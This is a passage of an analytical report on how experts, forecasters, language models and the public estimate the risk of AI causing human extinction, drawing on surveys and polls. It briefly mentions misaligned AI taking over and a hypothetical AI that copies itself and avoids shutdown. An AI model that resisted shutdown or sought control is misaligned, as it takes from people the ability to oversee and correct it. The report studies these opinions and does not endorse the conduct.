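People's estimates depend on what they are asked. Hinton accepts 10% for extinction within a decade, but *The Economics of p(doom)* lists him at about 50% for a catastrophe with no time limit. Some safety leaders also narrowed the meaning of disempowerment. One did not count a future in which humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence, so life under a benevolent guardian AI would probably not count as disempowerment.

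Differences in definition and deadline do not fully explain the disagreement, because estimates still varied widely when both were the same. The tournament experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters', and in 2023 the concerned group's final median was about 167 times the sceptics'.

However, the gap was much smaller when the Forecasting Research Institute asked both 2023 groups about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years. These included a major fall in population or very low well-being, as well as extinction. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2% would fall before 2100. That is far above the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then, so they must expect most of the harm to come later or to be less severe.

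### Do worried people go into AI safety?

Safety specialists as a group give higher estimates than other experts, as one would expect, since few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. The February 2026 survey acknowledges that its sample probably leaned towards people already convinced that these risks deserve dedicated attention. The concerned participants in the 2023 project came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

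Friendships can have a similar effect. Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with strong records, including several superforecasters. In one exercise, it estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 2% chance. The events differ, because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. But Samotsvety also says it found some members through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism.

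Self-selection helps explain why the groups differ, but not which of them is right. A volcanologist may study a particular volcano because she thinks it will erupt, but her choice doesn't affect whether it does. Self-selection is still a reason not to treat the specialists' agreement as agreement among people who started with open minds.

### Are the sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

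The data support this only weakly. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Squaring it shows that the two answers share about 5% of their variation. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, so it is unclear which causes which. And people can accept an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

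To test whether arguments change minds, Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to show that the reading had caused it. This was a weak test, however, because respondents read for only a few minutes and only 87 people reached this stage.

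The 2023 project tested the idea more thoroughly. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the sceptics could summarise the other side's arguments well. Their final estimate was still 0.12%. Some working engineers may be unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, but these sceptics knew them and rejected them.

### Do the worried expect faster progress?

Faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, so people who expect it should see more danger. The 2026 panel's experts followed this pattern. Their estimate for 2100 rose from 2% in the slow scenario to 10% in the rapid one, so their overall estimate should lie between the two. In an earlier round, described in a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts predicted that about 23% of panel members would later choose the rapid scenario for progress by 2030, and that 28% would choose the slow one. These predictions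 are not quite the experts' own probabilities for each scenario.

A fivefold difference is far too small to explain the 167-fold gap of 2023. Experts and superforecasters also expect fairly similar progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, their forecasts were close on most questions, and experts tended to predict more progress where the two groups differed.

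Safety leaders do expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Their survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of jobs, and their median date for it was 2033. The median expert on the panel expected AGI by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but that question asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Safety leaders who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

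In the 2023 project, the two groups disagreed mainly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both the concerned group and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which a forecast about the speed of AI research does not measure. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

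### Different starting assumptions

The 2023 participants also reasoned from different precedents. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants thought of what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected humanity to fare badly once AI became much more capable than people. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. That may be partly because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory.

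Field found a related division, in which respondents who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. But the two camps overlap. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

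If experts disagree mainly because of their starting assumptions, debate should change few minds, and events might change more. Debate did change few minds in 2023, though the sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, for example if METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found one that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to one of its best questions of this kind to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030. Asking the same 22 people again after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would usefully test how much a real incident changes their views.

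The idea that experts start from different assumptions fits the 2023 results better than the other explanations considered here. It is also the hardest to test, because almost any remaining disagreement could count as evidence for it.

### Why do language models agree on 10%?

AI systems disagree much less than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, the general version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

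Close agreement among the models is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had each worked out an answer alone, because those people's separate mistakes would tend to cancel out. The models' answers are not independent, and averaging them cannot remove an error they all share. Developers train the models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys and the arguments about them, and then adjust how they respond. In 18% of their explanations, the models explicitly referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like.

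The models did not simply repeat the median or the mean from the 2023 survey. But 10% is a common number in the debate, and Kauk also thinks their answers probably reflect an average of what people have written.

More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's answer rose from 7.0% at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as repetition of published human estimates. Kauk considers whether capable models might have some knowledge of their own abilities, but does not claim that the study shows this. Expensive models may have absorbed more of the writing on AI risk, and price is only a rough guide to capability. Developers could investigate by training a model without any published estimates and checking whether it still answered about 10%. Until someone does so, the 241 answers add almost nothing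 to the human evidence they probably came from. They could also distort that evidence if researchers consult a chatbot before answering the next survey.

### What does a probability of extinction mean?

When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on many days, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because there is no collection of similar planets on which people built advanced AI. A figure such as Hubinger's can only express how strongly he believes something. He should still follow some rules, for instance by not giving extinction within ten years a higher probability than extinction within fifty, and by revising his estimate when new evidence arrives. But two people could both follow these rules and give estimates as far apart as 0.12% and 20%.

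Waiting until 2100 might not settle the disagreement. Suppose an observer thinks the two groups of 2023 are equally likely to be right, and humanity reaches 2100 without an existential catastrophe from AI. The sceptics gave this outcome a probability of 99.88%, and the concerned group gave it 80%. The observer's confidence in the sceptics should then rise from 50% to only about 56%, which is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

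Forecasters' records on shorter-term questions provide some indirect evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers were known. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

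Experts were not more accurate in every field. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and experts were further off on the cost of clean hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. Experts may have expected faster change in general, which happened to be right for AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

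The most accurate participants were also just as worried about the long term as the least accurate. A good forecasting record over a few years does not show that a person can judge the likelihood of an unprecedented event several decades away. But given the misses on AI, sceptics whose low estimates depended on slow AI progress should now raise them, although the panel's fivefold difference suggests that the increase could be modest.

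A rough probability can still be useful if a wide range of estimates would lead to the same decision. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-management frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years intolerable. Someone who would support strict precautions at 1% does not need to know whether the chance is 5% or 25%. The difference between 0.12% and 20% could matter much more, because a person might reasonably accept the lower risk for the benefits of AI but refuse the higher one.

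## How many members of the public think AI could end humanity?

Pollsters usually offer the public a choice of phrases and rarely ask for a probability. The share of Americans who seem to fear the end of humanity ranges from about 4% to 73%, depending on the phrase. Nearly two-thirds see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Roughly a quarter of voters say extinction is likely, and about one in six adults thinks humanity's destruction is almost certain.

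### The six-country poll of September 2026

From 13 to 15 September 2026, the London research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 adults in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany for the news organisation Politico. Respondents rated the risk that AI would "destroy humanity". In each country, between 55% and 65% rated the risk "moderate" or higher, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that the share who saw at least a moderate risk was close to two-thirds in every country except Spain and Germany.

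In Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 Americans thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The share who fear for humanity is therefore 17% counting only the first group, 37% counting the first two, or 63% counting all three. Americans were also more pessimistic than people in the other five countries. If 12% is the six-country average for near-certain destruction, the other five must average about 11%.

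"Moderate" has no fixed meaning. An AI researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe might well call that a moderate or even a significant risk, since most people would hesitate to take a medicine that killed one patient in ten. Many of the 63% may therefore roughly agree with the typical AI researcher. "Destroy humanity" is also vague. Some respondents may have taken it to mean extinction, and others a ruined society or the loss of what they value in human life.

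The poll began five days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning. Public First asked whether staff at AI companies who give such warnings really think AI will kill everyone or are marketing their products, and in all six countries more people thought the staff were sincere (Dima, 2026, *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*). The news may have pushed the figures up, but a single poll cannot show by how much.

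Fewer people wanted to pause AI development than saw a danger in it. In each country, 45% to 51% thought AI was already advanced enough and favoured a pause, while 30% to 40% wanted development to continue for its benefits. In the United States, 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% of Americans saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity but did not choose a pause.

### What other pollsters asked

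In October 2025, Yahoo News and YouGov found that 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Eight months later, the magazine The Argument found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The Argument's sample left out people who are not registered to vote, but this cannot explain the whole difference. Suppose registered voters make up 70% of American adults. Even if every unregistered adult had called extinction likely, the share among all adults would have been only about 49%. A real fall of 26 points in eight months would be very unusual, and pollsters who repeat their questions found no comparable change. The wording is a better explanation, because people who imagine a ruined but surviving humanity can agree that AI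 will "destroy" it without agreeing that it will "go extinct". Other differences between the two samples could also account for some of the gap.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which reports that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This standard is very easy to meet, because a person can be somewhat concerned while believing that there is only a one in a hundred chance that AI will be able to threaten human survival, and that people would probably defeat the threat.

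Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose human misuse, and 33% chose autonomous agents. Much of the public's fear is therefore about war, crime or terrorism, and not all of the 73% expect machines to take over.

However, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults conducted between 16 and 18 September (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Harm is much broader than extinction, and after July's attack on Hugging Face, a respondent could reasonably think that AI had already caused some. Respondents were hopeful about AI's contribution to science, though pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

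The table sets the main American results side by side, from the lowest to the highest.

| Poll | Sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | AI is the likeliest cause of human extinction | about 4% |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
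| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race | 44% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | US adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
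| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

### How much does the wording matter?

YouGov tested its own wording in April 2023. In its first poll, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Critics pointed out that YouGov had just asked the same people whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then about a proposed pause in AI development. The question about the pause mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". These earlier questions might have worried people who had been calm before.

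YouGov therefore ran a second poll. It dropped the question about AI's intelligence and moved the question about a pause to the end. It first asked about the chance of human extinction from any cause, then listed AI among nine possible causes and let people call each one impossible. Only 10% said it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and 46% were again very or somewhat concerned.

The agreement is reassuring but does not prove that question order has no effect, because YouGov made several changes at once and their effects could have cancelled out. For example, removing the talk of profound risks might have lowered concern, while a long list of ways for humanity to die out might have raised it. YouGov could have tested the effect of order more directly by randomly splitting one sample in half and giving each half a different order.

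YouGov tested how the wording of a question affected support for a six-month AI pause. Support was 57% when the question simply asked about the pause, 61% when it cited technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included their critics' reply. Only about 330 people answered each version, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The period a question covers matters much more. When YouGov asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause, 18% said it was at least somewhat likely within the next decade, and 51% said so for the next millennium. Most polls about AI set no deadline, so some respondents may be thinking of their own lifetimes and others of the next thousand years.

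Naming a cause seems to raise the share who call extinction likely, just as it raises concern. In the same poll, 70% said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, though some of them may have been thinking more than a thousand years ahead, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Few of that 25% can really expect an invasion. Some probably meant only that it could happen, and others may have clicked through the list without much thought. The 44% who said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity must include people like this, so that figure overstates how many Americans really expect it to happen.

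A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that YouGov's question about concern is ambiguous. Respondents could take it to mean how worried they are, given how likely they think the outcome is, or how bad the outcome would be. In YouGov's results, 62% of people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because believers expect something good to follow. For AI the two shares were almost the same, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned, so the ambiguity may have had little effect on the total.

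In March 2026, 41% of respondents to a YouGov poll were very or somewhat concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race. That was five points below the 2023 figure for AI, even though the broader term includes AI. Opinion could have changed in the three years between the polls.

### What if people have to choose, or to think of AI themselves?

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the likeliest cause of human extinction, and only about 4% picked AI. The lowest published figures come from this question, and they don't contradict the higher ones. If everyone saw a 20% chance of extinction by nuclear war and a 15% chance of extinction by AI, nobody would pick AI, even though they would all be more worried about it than most AI researchers are.

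When people choose among possible causes of human extinction, nuclear war usually comes first. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three likely causes, and 55% included nuclear war, compared with 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic. AI ranked fifth for concern among the nine threats on YouGov's 2023 list, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

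The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, has repeatedly asked people to name possible causes of human extinction without suggesting any. The share who name AI has reached 34%. Respondents cannot be agreeing out of politeness or picking AI from a list, so their answers are good evidence that the idea has spread well beyond specialists.

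The Observatory's surveys are weaker evidence of how many people hold this view, because they use small opt-in samples. Even a random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of more than five points at this level, so a modest rise from one round to the next could be noise. Respondents can also name AI as a possible cause of extinction without thinking it likely.

Opt-in panels may attract people with an unusual interest in technology, but this probably has only a modest effect on estimates of concern about AI. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If a panel had ten points too many frequent users and ten points too few non-users, its estimate of concern would be about 2.6 points too high. Question wording changes the results by much more, although panels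 could be unusual in other ways too.

The prompted polls suggest that most Americans think AI could end humanity, but far fewer expect it to. The 17% who told Public First it was almost certain and the 27% of voters who called it likely are better estimates of how many expect it than the 63% or the 73%, though even these lower figures may include some careless answers.

### Has fear of extinction grown?

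The Argument and Public First asked different questions of different groups, so the gap between The Argument's 27% in June 2026 and Public First's 63% in September doesn't show that fear more than doubled over the summer. Measuring a trend requires asking similar samples the same question in the same way. Our World in Data, a research website, points out that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare.

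The best series on extinction is YouGov's question about AI ending the human race. In April 2023, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned. By 20 November 2023 the share was 43% (YouGov 2023; 1,989 adults). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for a question in the same terms, from a survey of 1,110 adults in late November and early December 2024. Concern then rose again, and YouGov found it higher later in 2025 than in March.

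Public fear seems to have fallen as the excitement of early 2023 wore off, even though AI systems kept improving, and then to have risen again. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so the level of fear in each of these polls may be wrong. The changes between polls are more trustworthy, since a panel that always attracts the same sort of people will be wrong in much the same way each time.

Conservatives did not share in the later rise. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The gap is now 17 points. Conservatives may be following President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down and, as Dima reports, called the warnings a hoax. But liberals may also have grown more suspicious of AI companies for reasons unrelated to extinction.

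Other polls from autumn 2026 found party gaps of varying size. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 17% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the same share as among voters on the left, but fewer Trump voters saw a significant risk (17%, compared with 26% on the left).

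### Trends in general attitudes to AI

Several organisations with better samples repeat the same questions over time, but not about extinction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest of these series. Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when 9% were more excited. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. Concern among adults under 30 has kept rising, and 55% of them are now more concerned than excited.

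Fear of extinction may have contributed to this, but worry about job losses probably contributed more. Pew Research Center also found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years.

Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also repeat their questions. Gallup (2026) asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 how AI compares with people at various tasks. The share who thought AI was worse fell by seven points for driving a car and six points for giving financial advice. Most of those who changed their minds now rate AI as about equal to people, and the share who rate it as better has barely grown. Even if many people agree that AI could be fatal, the public has not been persuaded of the idea of superintelligence, since it still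 doubts whether AI can drive better than a person.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a probability-based panel, with 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Both waves preceded the September warnings, so a third wave with the same questions would be a good test of how those warnings affected public opinion.

Some pollsters did ask the same question before and after the warnings, and general attitudes to AI barely changed. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 53% said so at the end of September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll series in which the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to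 39% in September. This was the highest since the series began in March, but with 1,277 people in the September poll, a three-point change could be chance.

### Are people afraid because they don't know AI?

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thinks the Politico results show a typical panic about a new technology. According to Dima, he argues that most people have not felt the benefits of AI but have heard many frightening stories about its future. He points out that in every country surveyed except Spain, at least a third of respondents used AI rarely or never. He expects people's fear to fade once they have more experience with AI.

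In YouGov's 2023 figures, 63% of frequent AI users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. If he were right, the frequent users would be less concerned. In the late-2024 survey described by MarketingProfs, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, compared with 36% overall. People who had ever worked in the technology industry were about as likely as others to tell YouGov in March 2026 that they feared extinction by a technology.

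Age could explain part of this pattern. Young people probably use AI more, and in 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov found that the young were also more worried about extinction in general, with 30% thinking humanity at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of the oldest group. Concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age, however, so the young are not simply more anxious about everything. Worried people may also be more inclined to read about AI and try it. These findings don't show that using AI makes people afraid, but they count against Chilson's claim that fear comes from a lack of experience.

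### What do people think outside Western countries?

Most polls about extinction specifically come from the United States, and the Politico poll covers only North America and western Europe. Surveys in the rest of the world measure more general attitudes. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, including several in the Asia-Pacific region, and found that more people were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. That concern could be about extinction or about something else, such as losing a job.

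In 2026 Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico and Vietnam. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between states. Concern about AI therefore extends well beyond the rich West. But the figure combines all 15 countries, so it could hide a large difference between, say, Germany and Nigeria. It also doesn't show why people were concerned, and five years is too short to capture people who fear a catastrophe later in the century. Indians and Nigerians together make up about a fifth of the world's population, but how many of them think AI could end humanity remains largely unknown.

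### Are experts less worried than the public?

Experts are far more hopeful than the public about the general effects of AI. In a pair of surveys Pew published in 2025, 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 56% of AI experts. An early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) similarly found that 17% of adults expected a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one.

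These figures are weak evidence of views on extinction, because an expert can expect AI to do the country good and still see a serious chance of disaster. Many experts hold both views, including nearly half of the optimists in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. A question about AI's expected effect can't show this, because respondents have to combine everything they foresee into a single answer.

In 2023, the median estimate of the risk from AI was 15% among Americans polled by Rethink Priorities and 5% among the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, even though the researchers' question covered more outcomes and had no deadline. The public seems to think extinction is more likely than researchers do, though many people who had never considered the question may have given a round number just to move on.

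The order is reversed for smaller disasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in mid-2026 about an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median member of the public 35%. Experts may have realised how easily an event could meet this threshold. Members of the public may have found it easier to imagine the end of the world, which many films depict, than a costly payment system failure. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to AI, and then mentioned "Terminator", according to the Los Angeles Times.

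The public and the experts therefore differ most over the benefits. Experts know more about what AI can do, but they also chose to work on it, and many earn their living from it. The public has more reason to ask who will gain. A software engineer and a truck driver could agree on what AI will be able to do by 2040 and still disagree about whether that is good. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 47% of Americans said the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37% in April 2025.

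## How firm is the public's worry, and what do people want done?

About two-thirds of Americans want AI development to slow down, and similar shares support a pause or strict regulation when a pollster describes one. But few call AI one of their most important issues, and it has rarely been the main reason for anyone's vote. Warnings about extinction also appeal to Americans less than warnings about jobs or children.

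### Do people who expect extinction make AI a priority?

In The Argument's poll of registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Jain adds that exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

Only about 2% of voters therefore both thought extinction likely and put AI near the top of the list. That is roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, compared with one in 18 of everyone else. These fractions are rough because they come from rounded percentages, but expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters ranked AI that high. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked it that high did not think extinction likely, so they probably had something else in mind, such as jobs.

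The Argument's headline overstated the result by saying that the 25% "don't care". A voter could care and still rank AI third, expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician can prevent it. Some may also have said "likely" without firmly believing it.

Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares the issue to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened in 2022.

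AI has also had low salience in Europe. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, even though around 60% of people in various polls say they worry about losing control of AI. Low salience matters because politicians can more easily ignore a majority that will not vote on the issue, which gives lobbyists more influence.

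### The American elections of November 2026

AI featured in the midterm elections mainly through data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI companies need. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

Very few voters called AI their main concern, however. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% named AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was the least common reason for people's votes, at 1%. But in exit polls, more than half of voters considered data centres a major factor (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

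These results are compatible. Someone who voted mainly over the cost of living might also oppose a data centre because it could raise her electricity bill, a connection Reason also makes. The 1% and 3% therefore understate AI's influence on the election, while the exit poll probably overstates it because its question was prompted.

Opposition to data centres is also a poor guide to fear of extinction. In August 2026, survey researchers found that 65% of 1,000 American adults opposed data centres in their communities, and asked them to say why in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the AI industry, and probably only some of them were thinking of human extinction.

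### Which warnings appeal to people?

When people rate several dangers separately, extinction ranks below more familiar ones. Ipsos (2026) polled 2,545 adults from a probability-based panel between 9 and 13 October for ABC News and The Washington Post. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, which is a lot of people for such an extreme outcome but was the smallest share for any of the risks.

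Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings were most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans from online panels answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

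Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. They ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public about AI risks. They accept the case for existential risk, so they had no obvious reason to want those messages to fail.

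Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations:

- Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold on to what they already believe.
- People underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, which makes stories about self-improving AI seem far-fetched.
- People engage more with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

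The experiment did not test any of these explanations, because it recorded what people chose but not why. The results don't fit well with the idea that people avoid reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored better than those about existential risk, and when focus groups discussed children, people often brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Personal relevance fits better, since most people know someone who could lose a job.

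The scores are also relative, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been persuasive. Because each theme had only three messages, one badly written message could lower its average a lot, as an odd line about AI as a therapist did for mental health. Other messages about extinction might have scored better.

No one signed a petition during the test. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the most compelling message might produce little political action. The researchers did not contact respondents again, so the test cannot show whether any change in attitude lasted even a week. The test also took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026, which may have made extinction seem less remote.

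### The survey at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues give "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message that most people are likely to dismiss. The phrase is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience.

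Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Those 89 answered the general version of the AI Impacts question by choosing one of seven ranges, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Their mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 29 people gave a higher answer, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the change because the smallest possible move in the middle of the scale is 20 points.

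People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's counterarguments, but two people are too few to show a pattern.

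Chance is unlikely to explain 29 increases against six decreases, because random changes of mind should go up about as often as down. But the survey had no control group, such as similar people who heard a different lecture between the two surveys, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of sitting in a worried crowd or wanting to please the speaker. Unconvinced people may also have left early, since 40 of those who took the first survey did not take the second. Field's small experiment with short texts did include a comparison text, and it found no clear change.

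The audience was also very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, compared with only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to spend an evening on a book about the end of the world are probably more open to its argument than people who don't. The event suggests that an hour of discussion can raise interested newcomers' estimates of the risk, at least briefly, but it does not show that the same talk would persuade the wider public or change how anyone later votes.

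### Do people want a pause or a ban?

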